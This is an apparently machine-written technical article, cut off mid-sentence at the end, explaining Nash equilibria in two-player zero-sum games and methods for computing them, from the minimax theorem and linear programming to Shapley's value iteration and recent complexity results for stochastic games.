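# Nash equilibria in zero-sum multi-agent reinforcement learning and how they are computed

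## What does it mean to solve a zero-sum game?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent receives numerical rewards for what happens to it and tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. In a zero-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to zero, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. Chess is zero-sum if a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Two-player poker is also zero-sum, because each player wins the chips that the other loses.

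For a single agent in a fixed environment, solving the problem means finding the behaviour that earns the most reward. With two opposed agents, this goal is not well defined, because the reward for a behaviour depends on what the opponent does. The usual goal is instead a Nash equilibrium, which for two players is a pair of strategies that no opponent can exploit.

A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Researchers who store the rule in a neural network usually call it a policy. A pure strategy always takes the same action in the same situation. A mixed strategy spreads its probability over several actions.

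### Why players randomise

Rock-paper-scissors shows why a player may need to randomize. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who has noticed, and the same goes for any other pattern the opponent can predict. Against a player who chooses each action with probability 1/3, however, rock, paper and scissors each win a third of the time, lose a third of the time and draw otherwise, for an average payoff of zero. The opponent gains nothing even by knowing the full strategy in advance, as long as the result of each random draw stays secret.

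The right mixture is usually uneven. Raghavan, in *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, works through a game in which one player picks a card numbered 1, 2 or 3 and the other tries to guess it, hearing "high" or "low" after each wrong guess. The guesser pays the picker one unit per guess. Starting with 2 guarantees at most two guesses, but a picker who expects it will avoid 2, and a guesser who expects that will start with 1 or 3. In the solution, the picker chooses 1 and 3 with probability 2/5 each and 2 with probability 1/5. The guesser starts with 2 with probability 3/5. Otherwise, the guesser starts at one end and, if that is wrong, guesses the other end next. The average payment is then 9/5, and neither player can improve it by changing strategy alone. Without randomising, the most the picker could guarantee receiving is 1, and the least the guesser could guarantee as a limit on their payment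 is 2.

### The minimax theorem and Nash's definition

The central theorem of the subject closes the gap between 1 and 2. Suppose the first player must choose a strategy knowing that the second will find the most damaging reply. The most the first player can guarantee is the "max min" of the payoff, which is the maximum, over the first player's strategies, of the minimum that the second player can impose. The "min max" is the lowest upper limit that the second player can put on the first player's payoff. The min max is never below the max min, and with pure strategies it can be above it, as in the card game.

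Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games"), proved that the two numbers are equal in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, if the players may randomise. This result is the minimax theorem, and the common number is called the value of the game. The first player can guarantee a payoff of at least this value, and the second can prevent the first from getting more. Émile Borel had studied such games in the early 1920s but did not prove the theorem, and according to Raghavan he suspected that some games might have no value even with randomising.

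Von Neumann's setting also included games with many moves. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, describes how the 1928 paper treats a strategy as a complete plan that specifies a decision for every situation that could arise. Once each player has fixed a plan, only chance events, such as the deal of the cards, can still affect the outcome, and von Neumann replaced these by their average effect. This reduces a game with many moves to one in which each player makes a single choice, that of a plan, without seeing the other's. In the card game above, "start with 1, then try 3" is one such plan.

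*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines one combination of strategies as "countering" another if each strategy in the first earns its player the most possible against the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself, which means that each strategy is a best response to the rest and no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The definition does not mention guarantees or worst cases, and it applies to any number of players with any rewards. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) gives an improved proof that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium.

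In a two-player zero-sum game, the equilibrium strategies are the ones with the best worst-case payoff, because an opponent who maximizes its own payoff also minimizes the other player's. Suppose the first player's payoff at an equilibrium is *v*. The second player cannot gain by deviating, so the first player's strategy guarantees at least *v* against any reply. The first player cannot gain by deviating either, so the second player's strategy limits the first player's payoff to at most *v*. The game's value must therefore be *v*. Conversely, if one strategy guarantees the first player at least *v* and the other limits that payoff to at most *v*, then the two played together yield exactly *v*, neither player can do better by deviating alone, and the pair is an equilibrium.

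### A worked example

In a matrix game, two players each choose one action simultaneously, and a payoff table gives the result. The table below lists what the first player receives. The second player receives the negative of that amount.

| | Second player: Left | Second player: Right |
|---|---|---|
| First player: Top | 2 | −1 |
| First player: Bottom | −1 | 1 |

In every cell, one player would do better by switching, so no pair of pure strategies is stable here. Suppose the first player chooses Top with probability *p*. Their average payoff is 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 against Left and −*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 2*p* against Right. The second player will choose the column that makes this payoff smaller. Since 3*p* − 1 rises with *p* and 1 − 2*p* falls, the smaller of the two is largest when 3*p* − 1 = 1 − 2*p*. This gives *p* = 2/5 and a payoff of 1/5.

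The table is symmetric about its diagonal, so the same calculation applies to the second player, who also takes the first action, Left, with probability 2/5. This limits the first player's expected payoff to 1/5, and the value of the game is 1/5.

The first player uses Top, the row with the largest prize, less than half the time. Raising that prize from 2 to 5 lowers the probability of Top to 1/4. Each player's equilibrium probabilities depend on the opponent's incentives. If the first player chose Top more often, the second player would respond with Right, where Top loses. Nash showed that strategies form an equilibrium if and only if every action played with positive probability is a best response. Any two actions that a player uses must therefore have the same expected payoff, so each player's mixture must leave the opponent indifferent between the actions the opponent uses.

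### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Learning algorithms rarely reach an exact equilibrium, so researchers need a measure of how far off they are. The standard one is the duality gap, also known as the Nash gap or NashConv. It is the highest payoff the first player could get against the second player's strategy, minus the payoff the first player would get if the second player best responded to the first player's strategy.

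Suppose both players in the game above choose each action half the time. Against the second player's even mixture, Top earns (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 and Bottom earns 0, so the first player's best response is Top, which earns 0.5. Against the first player's even mixture, Left gives the first player 0.5 and Right gives 0, so the second player's best response is Right, which leaves the first player with 0. The duality gap is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5.

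Exploitability is half of that, 0.25. It is the average amount a worst-case opponent wins by playing each role half the time, winning 0.5 as the first player and 0 as the second. Averaging over the roles matters because this game favours the first player by 1/5, and an opponent should get no credit for being assigned the better role.

The gap is the sum of the two players' shortfalls. The second player could have held the first to 0.2 but let a best responder take 0.5, a shortfall of 0.3. The first player could have secured 0.2 but secured 0, a shortfall of 0.2. Neither shortfall can be negative, so the gap is zero only when both are zero, which happens exactly at equilibrium. Ding (2026), in the Princeton doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning*, applies the same decomposition to games with many steps.

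The opponent in this measurement must be a best responder rather than an equilibrium player. In the example, every first-player strategy earns exactly 1/5 against the second player's equilibrium mixture, so results against that mixture would not distinguish a good first player from a bad one. In rock-paper-scissors, always choosing rock breaks even against equilibrium play, but its exploitability is 1, the highest possible in the game.

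An approximate equilibrium is a pair of strategies with a small duality gap. Ding calls a pair an α-approximate equilibrium if its duality gap is at most α. Under another common definition, neither player can gain more than some amount ε by changing strategy alone. The duality gap equals the sum of the two players' possible gains, so a gap of at most ε means that neither player can gain more than ε, while possible gains of at most ε each allow a gap of up to 2ε. When both players mix evenly in the example, the first player earns 0.25 on average, and each player could gain 0.25 by deviating. The pair is therefore a 0.5-approximate equilibrium by Ding's definition and a 0.25-approximate one by the other. Both measures are in the units of the game's rewards, so a gap of 0.5 is large in a game whose payoffs run from −1 to 2 but would be negligible in one whose payoffs run into the thousands.

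### Why equilibrium is a reasonable target here

A game can have many equilibria, which in general is a serious problem. Nash gave a small example in which two players each choose between two options. If they match, both receive 1. Otherwise, both lose 10. Matching on either option is an equilibrium, but if one player aims for the first and the other for the second, both lose 10 even though each plays an equilibrium strategy. In a third equilibrium, both players choose at random and each receives −4.5 on average. A player who has computed an equilibrium of this game still does not know what to do or what to expect.

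Two-player zero-sum games never have this problem. Suppose such a game has two equilibria, and the first player takes a strategy from one while the second takes a strategy from the other. The first player's strategy guarantees the value of the game, and the second player's strategy caps the payoff at that same value, because the game has only one value. By the argument given earlier, the mismatched pair is therefore also an equilibrium. Nash called this property interchangeability and noted that two-player zero-sum games always have it. He had already observed in the 1950 paper that any two equilibria of such a game give each player the same payoff, and that this can fail in other games. If two strategies each guarantee the value, so does any weighted average of them, so a player's optimal strategies form a convex set.

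The designer of a game-playing agent can therefore look for one player's equilibrium strategy without knowing which equilibrium the opponent is playing, or whether the opponent is playing one at all. Whatever the opponent does, the agent will average at least the value of the game, and if it takes each seat half the time, it will at least break even. These guarantees do not reliably hold in games with more than two players, even when the rewards sum to zero.

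Kjeldsen mentions the old criticism that the minimax solution is too defensive, since it is the best one can do in the worst case. The criticism is partly fair. In the worked example, the equilibrium strategy earns 1/5 against an opponent who always plays Left, while Top would earn 2. But a player who always plays Top is predictable, and an opponent who notices will switch to Right and win 1 each round. Equilibrium is the natural aim when the opponent is strong, unknown, or able to adapt.

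### Three kinds of game

Matrix games are the simplest of the three kinds that researchers in this field study. The other two add time and secrecy.

A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, moves through states. In each state, both players choose an action simultaneously, and the state and the two actions determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. Games with alternating moves also fit this definition if the player who is not moving has only one available action. A matrix game is a Markov game with one state and one step. Ding defines the two-player zero-sum version over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. At each step, the second player's reward is the negative of the first player's. The payoff is the expected total reward.

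Some games have no fixed end, so the total reward may be infinite. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward *t* steps away by γ^*t*. The discount factor in effect sets how far ahead the players look. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) relates discounted games to games with a fixed end by treating 1/(1 − γ) as the effective horizon, so a factor of 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps.

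Markov games also have a value and an equilibrium, and the duality gap works as before, with the total payoff from the starting state in place of a single payoff. Ding points out that the existence of a value and an equilibrium here is a different theorem from the one for matrix games. In a matrix game, the average payoff changes linearly as one player shifts probability from one action to another. In a Markov game, a player's early choices alter how often later states occur, and therefore how much the same player's later choices count, so the payoff is no longer linear in that player's strategy. Markov games are still workable because fixing one player's strategy turns the game into an ordinary single-agent problem for the other, so finding a best response is a standard reinforcement learning task.

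Solving a Markov game also requires good play in states that equilibrium play never reaches. Freihaut and colleagues show this with a three-state game. From the starting state, the second player moves either to a state worth 0 or to one where the players face a matrix game worth 1 to the first player. At equilibrium the second player always chooses the state worth 0, so a learner who copies recordings of equilibrium play never sees the matrix game and does not learn how to play it. An opponent can then profit by going there, even though the same move would lose against an equilibrium player. Freihaut and colleagues prove that for any method that learns only from a fixed set of such recordings, some game of this type leaves an expected gap of at least (*H* − 1)/60, where *H* is the number of steps, however many recordings the method has.

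In an imperfect-information game, players do not see everything. Poker is the standard example. A player who holds a pair of kings sees the same thing whether the opponent holds aces or nothing, and so must use the same action probabilities in both cases. An information set is all the situations that a player cannot tell apart, and a strategy assigns one set of action probabilities to each information set. Vohra (2015) credits the mathematician Harold Kuhn with inventing this format, which represents a game as a tree that branches at every move and every deal. Rock-paper-scissors also fits it if one player moves first and the second player's three possible situations form a single information set.

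A drawback of the game tree is that two sequences of moves leading to the same position remain separate branches, whereas a Markov game merges them into one state. Ding notes that the number of information sets generally grows exponentially with the length of the game.

Von Neumann's reduction can in principle turn both of these richer kinds of game into matrix games, with one row or column for each complete plan. In practice the matrix is too large to write down. In a Markov game with 10 states, 10 steps and 2 actions per player, a plan must fix one of two actions for each of the 100 combinations of state and step, so each player has 2^100 pure strategies, or about 10^30. Most algorithms in this field exploit the structure of a game to avoid writing out the matrix.

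### What a learner knows

The discussion so far has assumed that the rules are known. Given the payoff table, or the full list of states, rewards and transition probabilities, solving the game is purely a computational problem. A reinforcement learner initially knows only which actions are available and what it currently observes, which is the state in a Markov game or its information set in a game like poker. It does not know the reward table or the transition probabilities, so it must estimate whatever it needs of them by taking actions and observing the rewards and where those actions lead.

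A learning agent often does not see what its opponent did. Under bandit feedback, each player sees only the payoff of the action it took, not the payoffs its other actions would have given. In the worked example, a first player who tries Top and receives −1 cannot tell whether Top is a poor action or the opponent happened to choose Right this time. The opponent's strategy is also hidden, and if the opponent is also learning, that strategy changes from round to round, so old experience becomes outdated. Training by self-play, in which an agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, solves part of this problem because the designer controls both sides and can pool their observations. However, the agent still does not know the rules or how exploitable it is. Measuring exploitability requires finding a best response, which is a second learning problem in the same unknown game.

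## How is an equilibrium computed when the game is fully known?

The standard tool for a matrix game is linear programming, which maximises or minimises a linear quantity, such as profit, subject to linear inequalities, such as limits on labour and materials. The player wants a mixed strategy that guarantees a payoff against every reply, including the opponent's infinitely many mixed replies. Checking the opponent's single actions is enough, because the payoff against a mixed reply is an average of the payoffs against the actions in it, so at least one of those actions is at least as bad for the player as the mixture. The guarantee therefore takes only one inequality per opponent action.

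### The two players' programs

The first player looks for a mixture *p* and the largest number *u* such that *p* earns at least *u* against every column. The second player looks for a mixture *q* and the smallest number *v* such that no row earns more than *v* against *q*. For the worked example of the previous section, with payoffs 2 and −1 in the top row and −1 and 1 in the bottom row, the programs are:

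| First player | Second player |
|---|---|
| maximise *u* | minimise *v* |
| 2*p*₁ − *p*₂ ≥ *u* (against Left) | 2*q*₁ − *q*₂ ≤ *v* (for Top) |
| −*p*₁ + *p*₂ ≥ *u* (against Right) | −*q*₁ + *q*₂ ≤ *v* (for Bottom) |
| *p*₁ + *p*₂ = 1, neither negative | *q*₁ + *q*₂ = 1, neither negative |

Both have the optimum 1/5, at the probabilities 2/5 and 3/5.

The two values agree because the programs are duals, meaning that each bounds the other. If *p* and *u* satisfy the left-hand column, averaging its two inequalities with the weights *q*₁ and *q*₂ shows that *p* earns at least *u* against *q*. Averaging the right-hand inequalities with the weights *p*₁ and *p*₂ shows that the same payoff is at most *v*. So *u* ≤ *v*, and every mixture the second player tries puts a ceiling on what the first player can guarantee. An even mixture gives a ceiling of 0.5, and the mixture (2/5, 3/5) lowers it to 0.2.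 By the strong duality theorem of linear programming, the lowest ceiling equals the highest guarantee if each program has a solution that satisfies its constraints. This is always true for games, since any mixture guarantees some payoff. Von Neumann's minimax theorem follows, and the two optimal mixtures form a Nash equilibrium. For mixtures that are not optimal, the smallest *v* that *q* allows minus the largest *u* that *p* allows is the duality gap defined earlier.

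### Turning linear programs into games

*A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem* (Adler, Bullinger and Vazirani, 2024) describes turning a zero-sum game into a linear program as the easy direction of an equivalence. The hard direction turns a linear program into a game, so that a method for solving games can also solve linear programs.

Some linear programs can be turned into a zero-sum game by rescaling alone. Suppose a program maximises Σ *c*ⱼ*x*ⱼ subject to constraints Σ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ ≤ *b*ᵢ, with no *x*ⱼ negative and every *b*ᵢ and *c*ⱼ positive. Adler and colleagues take the game with payoff *a*ᵢⱼ/(*b*ᵢ*c*ⱼ) in row *i* and column *j*. If the program has an optimum, the value of the game is 1 divided by that optimum, and the players' optimal mixtures are rescaled solutions of the program and its dual. For example, maximising 2*x* subject to 4*x* ≤ 8 gives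 4, and the game with the single entry 4/(8 × 2) has the value 1/4.

Von Neumann had done this in 1953 for the problem of assigning *n* workers to *n* jobs to maximize the total worth of the pairings. In his game, one player hides in a worker–job pair and the other guesses a worker or a job. If the guess is correct, the hider loses 1 divided by the worth of the pair. If the best assignment has total worth *W*, the hider should hide only in that assignment's pairs, choosing each with probability proportional to its worth. The hider then loses 1/*W* on average, whatever the other player guesses.

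George Dantzig's 1951 construction was meant to turn any linear program into a zero-sum game. Both players have the same actions, with one for each constraint, one for each variable and one extra. The payoffs change sign when the players swap roles, so the value of the game is 0. An optimal mixture contains candidate solutions to the program and its dual. If the extra action has a positive probability *t*, dividing the rest of the mixture by *t* gives optimal solutions to both. If *t* is zero, the mixture may be a proof that one of the programs has no solution, or it may be uninformative. For example, suppose we maximise *x* subject to *x* ≤ 1 and the empty constraint 0·*x* ≤ 0. The empty constraint becomes a row of zeros in the game. Always playing that row is optimal because it earns 0 against everything, but it gives no information about the solution *x* = 1.

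Dantzig knew about this gap, but according to Adler and colleagues, others treated the reduction as complete for about fifty years. Ilan Adler fixed it in 2013 by adding a row to the game. In 2023 von Stengel, and separately Brooks and Reny, refined the fix so that the game also gives a proof when a linear program has no solution. These fixes require rational data and put very large numbers in the payoff table. Within those limits, matrix games and linear programs are the same computational problem, so a faster method for one is also a faster method for the other.

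### What an exact solution costs

How fast linear programs can be solved has been a major question in optimisation for decades, and the latest partial answer is only days old. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that mathematicians have known how to solve linear programs in weakly polynomial time since Khachiyan's result on the ellipsoid method. This means the running time is polynomial in the number of variables, constraints and digits in the data. Longer numbers slow down each operation and also increase the number of operations the method performs.

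On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, one whose number of operations is at most a polynomial in the number of variables and constraints. An exact equilibrium of a matrix game with *m* rows and *n* columns can therefore be found with a number of additions, multiplications, divisions and comparisons that is polynomial in *m* and *n*, whether the payoffs are 1 and −1 or fifty-digit fractions. This bound is for the worst case. In practice, computers were already routinely solving games with thousands of actions per player.

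OpenAI's release on the same day also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is relevant to the simplex method, the classic way to solve these programs. The solutions allowed by a linear program form a many-sided solid, and the simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner. The conjecture was that a short path always exists. Since it is false, no version of the method that visits only exact corners can run in polynomial time on every program. Huiberts considers the practical relevance small. The smallest solid in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, and simplex codes used in practice change the data slightly, which makes a polynomial running time provable.

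When the table is too large for these methods, the usual choice is a first-order method, which uses the table only through matrix-vector products. Multiplying the table by the second player's mixture gives the payoff of every row against that mixture, and a similar product does the same for the columns. The method then shifts both mixtures slightly towards the better actions and repeats. This gives an approximate equilibrium, and the number of products needed depends on the accuracy ε. When the payoffs lie in a constant range, methods by Nemirovski (2004) and Nesterov (2005) need about 1/ε products. That remained the best count until 2025, when a deterministic algorithm reduced it to about ε^(−8/9). For ε = 0.001 this is a drop from 1,000 to about 460, and for ε = 0.000001 from a million to about 215,000. Both counts leave out logarithmic factors, which could easily cancel the improvement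 at moderate accuracy. The improvement is of theoretical interest because 1/ε had looked like a natural limit.

Games with hidden information can be solved with different linear programs, whose size is proportional to the size of the game tree instead of the number of complete plans. A later section covers these programs with the other methods for poker-like games.

### Shapley's value iteration

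A Markov game does not reduce to one table of manageable size, but it does reduce to one small table per state. Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in 1953 with an argument that proves the value exists and also computes it. The procedure now goes by the name of value iteration:

1. Guess a value *v*(*s*) for every state *s*. Zero will do.
2. For every state, write down a payoff table. The entry for a pair of actions is the immediate reward plus γ, the discount factor, times the average of *v* over the possible next states.
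3. Solve each table as a matrix game, and make its value the new *v*(*s*). Go back to step 2.

The guess estimates the value of everything that happens after the current move. If it starts at zero, the values after *t* rounds are exact for the game cut off after *t* steps. A game with a fixed horizon *H* is therefore solved after *H* rounds, which amounts to working backwards from the last move.

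Without a horizon, we have to show that the numbers converge. If two guesses differ by at most *d* in every state, their tables differ by at most γ*d* in every entry, because the guess is multiplied by γ before it enters the table. Raising every entry of a table by the same amount raises the value of the matrix game by that amount, and raising only some entries never lowers the value. So if no entry changes by more than γ*d*, neither does the value. One round of the procedure therefore shrinks the largest difference between any two guesses to at most γ times its previous size. Because γ is less than 1, the procedure is a contraction, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point, a set of numbers that another round leaves unchanged.

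Those numbers are the values of the game. A first player who always plays the optimal mixture for the current state's table has an expected payoff of at least *v*(*s*), counting the value assigned to the next state. The same holds in each later state, and discounting makes the payoff after many steps negligible. The second player can likewise hold the expected payoff to at most *v*(*s*). Both players therefore have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state.

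A game with a single state shows the procedure at work. Each player has two actions. The first player receives 1 if the two players choose the same action and 0 otherwise, and play continues only after both choose their first action. The discount factor is 1/2. If *v* is the value, the table is:

| | Second player: first action | Second player: second action |
|---|---|---|
| First player: first action | 1 + *v*/2 | 0 |
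| First player: second action | 0 | 1 |

A table with positive entries *a* and *b* on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the value *ab*/(*a* + *b*). Here this gives *v* = (1 + *v*/2)/(2 + *v*/2), or *v*² + 3*v* − 2 = 0. The positive solution is (√17 − 3)/2, about 0.5616. Value iteration starting from 0 produces 0.5, then 0.5556, then 0.5610. The error shrinks roughly tenfold per round, much faster than the halving that the contraction argument guarantees. At equilibrium both players choose their first action with probability 1 − *v*, about 0.438. As in the matrix example, they use the action with the larger prize less often.

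This game's data are only 0, 1 and 1/2, but its value involves √17, which is irrational, so linear programming cannot compute it exactly. If a linear program with rational data has an optimum, that optimum is rational, because it occurs at a corner of the allowed region, where linear equations with rational coefficients determine every coordinate. A computer can still approximate the value to any desired precision, or store the equation that defines it.

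To turn approximate values into a strategy, a player can solve each state's table using the estimates and play the resulting mixtures. If the estimates are within ε of the true values, this strategy may fall short of the game's value by as much as 2γε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the estimates can produce a shortfall of nearly 2.

In turn-based games, where only one player moves in each state, optimal strategies are easy to find from the exact values if rewards are discounted. Each player picks an action that attains the value, which takes time proportional to the size of the game, as Dorfman and Zwick (2026) note in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*. In mean-payoff games, two players move a token around a graph forever, and the payoff is the long-run average reward per step. Dorfman and Zwick prove that finding optimal strategies from the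 exact values of these games is as hard, up to polynomial factors, as solving the games without the values. This holds even if an optimal strategy for one player is already known, since a best response to that strategy is easy to compute but may not be optimal.

### Policy iteration, and how it can cycle

Value iteration keeps refining its value estimates long after the strategies have stopped changing. With a single agent, policy iteration avoids this. It computes the exact long-run value of the current policy, switches in every state to the action that is best given those values, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

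Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed the obvious extension to two players in 1969. It computes the value of the current pair of strategies against each other, solves every state's table with those values, and moves both players to the new equilibrium mixtures. Van der Wal showed in 1978 that this method can cycle forever. This can happen even in a game with one state, such as the one with the rewards below. In this game, γ is 3/4 and play always continues, except that after Top and Right it continues only with probability 1/3.

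| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 6 |
| Bottom | 2 | 1 |

Starting from a guess of 0, the equilibrium of the table is Top and Left, and playing that pair forever is worth 3/(1 − 3/4) = 12. If continuing is worth 12, the entries become 12 and 9 in the top row and 11 and 10 in the bottom row. The equilibrium is then Bottom and Right, which is worth 1/(1 − 3/4) = 4 when played forever. If continuing is worth 4, the entries become 6 and 7 in the top row and 5 and 4 in the bottom row, so the equilibrium is Top and Left again and the estimate returns to 12. The procedure keeps alternating between 12 and 4 and never reaches the true value of 8, at Top and Right.

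The first player cannot count on 12, because that value assumes the second player will keep choosing Left, which stops being sensible once the second player recalculates. Hoffman and Karp had published a sound method in 1966. It keeps a strategy for only one player and evaluates it against the opponent's best response, which is found by solving an ordinary single-agent problem. In the example, always choosing Top is worth 12 if the second player always chooses Left and 6/(1 − 1/4) = 8 if the second player always chooses Right, so the evaluation is 8. With 8 as the value of continuing, the table's equilibrium is Top and Right with value 8, and the method stops. If the method starts from Bottom instead, the evaluation is 4, and the next step switches to Top and reaches 8.

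The strategy's guarantee never falls from one round to the next. Let *v* be the guarantee of the current strategy. The new mixtures are the best ones available in tables that contain *v*, so playing them for one step and then collecting *v* guarantees at least *v*. The same is true of playing them for two steps, and so on to the infinite game. The new guarantee is also at least as good as the result of one round of value iteration from *v*, so, counted in rounds, the method converges at least as fast as Shapley's. Each round takes more computation, because it includes solving a single-agent problem to completion.

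When players take turns, the method also finishes. *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm* (Zwick, 2026) describes the version that changes one action at a time. Players who alternate don't need to randomise, so each has finitely many strategies to consider. In a discounted game, any suboptimal strategy has at least one single-action change that improves its guarantee, and since the guarantee never falls, no strategy comes up twice. With simultaneous moves, there are infinitely many mixed strategies to consider, and the method generally approaches the value without reaching it. In the √17 game, it could not reach the value using rational numbers.

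### Discount factors close to 1

The running time depends on whether γ is treated as a constant. For a constant such as 0.99, value iteration is efficient for both simultaneous-move and turn-based games. It takes about ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ) rounds to reduce the error to a fraction ε of its starting value, or roughly 1,400 rounds for a millionfold reduction at γ = 0.99, and each round solves one matrix game per state. Strategy iteration, as policy iteration is called in this literature, solves turn-based games exactly. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick proved that it is strongly polynomial when the discount factor is a constant, as Mei, Sun and Ye (2026) recount in *The Simple Strategy-Iteration Method is Strongly Polynomial*.

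However, the bound and the number of rounds of value iteration both contain the factor 1/(1 − γ), which can be very large if γ is part of the input. For example, 1 − 2^(−50) takes only about fifty binary digits to write, but with this γ the factor is about 10^15. A method that needs that many rounds takes time exponential in the length of its input. The same difficulty arises in games without discounting, such as mean-payoff games, because they are usually solved as discounted games with γ extremely close to 1.

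For turn-based games with no restriction on γ, there is a short proof of whether the value exceeds a given threshold, whichever the answer is. The proof is one player's optimal strategy, which anyone can check by solving a single-agent problem. Problems of this kind often turn out to have polynomial algorithms, but for decades nobody found one for these games. The best methods were randomised. The one that Zwick analyses removes one of a player's unused actions at random, solves the smaller game recursively, and then checks whether the removed action would improve the answer. If that player has two actions in each of *n* states, the expected number of improvement steps is at most *e*^(2√*n*). For 100 states, that is about half a billion, compared with 2^100, or about 10^30, possible strategies. This growth is subexponential but still faster than any polynomial.

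Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026) proved a theorem about contractions in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points*. Feodorov and Haslebacher used it to develop the first deterministic subexponential algorithm for mean-payoff games and simple stochastic games. In a simple stochastic game, the players take turns, the next move is random at some positions, and one player tries to reach a target that the other tries to avoid.

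*A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, October 2026) goes further by replacing the slow approach to the fixed point with a search. The algorithm keeps a box, with one dimension per state, that contains the true values. In each round it moves one of the two faces in every dimension inward by an eighth of the box's width, so the width shrinks to seven eighths regardless of γ. A tenfold gain in accuracy takes about 17 rounds, while the standard bound for value iteration at γ = 0.999999 is about 2.3 million. The computation in each round goes into finding which face can move without excluding the true value. The algorithm splits the dimensions into two halves and solves both smaller problems recursively, but the resulting answers are reliable only when the true value lies very close to a face. It then combines many of these weak answers by majority vote.

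With *d* states, the total number of operations is at most (log(1/((1 − γ)ε)))^(*C* log² *d*) for some constant *C*. This bound is quasipolynomial, meaning that its exponent grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size. Soleymani and Farina obtain exact solutions of simple stochastic games in quasipolynomial time, and approximate values for Shapley's games with simultaneous moves. Exact solutions are possible in the first case because turn-based games with rational data have rational values, which can be recovered by rounding a close enough approximation. Simultaneous-move games can have irrational values, such as (√17 − 3)/2, for which this rounding does not work.

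At about the same time, an unreleased OpenAI model produced quasipolynomial algorithms for deterministic and stochastic mean-payoff games and for the related parity games (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). Soleymani and Farina point out that these algorithms use a property specific to games, namely that raising the guess in one state never lowers the result in another. Their own method works for any contraction of the same kind.

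### From quasipolynomial to polynomial

*Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (October 2026) proves that variants of policy iteration run in polynomial time on average when the data of any game, even the worst case, are slightly perturbed at random. Instances that are hard for these methods therefore depend on precise values in the game's data.

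When the game is not perturbed, the worst-case running time depends heavily on the details of the method. Mei and colleagues showed in June 2026 that simple strategy iteration, which changes one action at a time, is strongly polynomial for deterministic turn-based games in which no cycle contains moves of both players. Chess and Go fit this description if one treats forbidden repetitions as the end of the game. *Simple Strategy-Iteration with Dantzig's Rule is not Strongly Polynomial* (2026) shows that this guarantee does not extend to all deterministic turn-based games when the method picks each change by a rule that Dantzig devised for the simplex method.

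*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, November 2026) gives a different algorithm that succeeds where that one fails. It solves deterministic discounted turn-based games in a number of operations that is polynomial in the size of the graph and independent of both the rewards and γ. The algorithm maintains a strategy for each player and computes what each strategy guarantees against a best response, as Hoffman and Karp did for one player. The true value always lies between the two guarantees, and each update at least halves the largest distance between them. The paper extends the result to mean-payoff games with *k* random positions, which take *N*^(*O*(2^*k*)) operations on a graph of size *N*. For *k* = 0, this gives a strongly polynomial algorithm for deterministic mean-payoff games, a case that was still open in October. The bound is also polynomial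 for any other constant *k*, but the exponent doubles with each additional random position, so the bound is useless when there are many.

*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reported on 28 November a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the optimal strategy in a stochastic zero-sum game with perfect information, in which players take turns and see everything. The algorithm does not need the restriction on random positions. Andersson and Miltersen had earlier proved that simple stochastic games and turn-based stochastic games with discounted or mean payoffs are equivalent up to polynomial factors, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the others.

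Games with simultaneous moves are harder to solve than turn-based ones. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, study them for long-run average rewards and for reaching a target. In target games, a nearly optimal strategy may need probabilities as small as 1/2^(2^*n*), which take exponentially many digits to write out. With average rewards, it may need unlimited memory of past play. So a strategy cannot always serve as a short proof of the value, as it does in turn-based games. Asadi and Chatterjee prove that approximate values still have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time, even for discount factors extremely close to 1. Their result does not provide a polynomial-time method for finding the values.

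Deciding exactly whether the value reaches a given threshold appears even harder. Asadi and Chatterjee show that it is at least as hard as PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether a number produced by a short sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications is positive. Repeated squaring can make such numbers too long to write out after a few dozen steps, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding their sign.

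## Why do agents that learn at the same time tend to go in circles?

Van der Wal's example of policy iteration cycled because each update assumed that the opponent would keep playing as before. Agents that learn at the same time usually make the same assumption, often implicitly. The convergence guarantees of single-agent reinforcement learning require a fixed environment, in which an action taken in a given state always has the same chances of leading to each reward and next state, so averages over many trials approach the true values. When two agents learn together, each is part of the other's environment, so each one's environment changes whenever the other learns. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity. It arises even if the rules never change, and Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, distinguish it from changes in the game itself, such as payoffs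 that drift over time.

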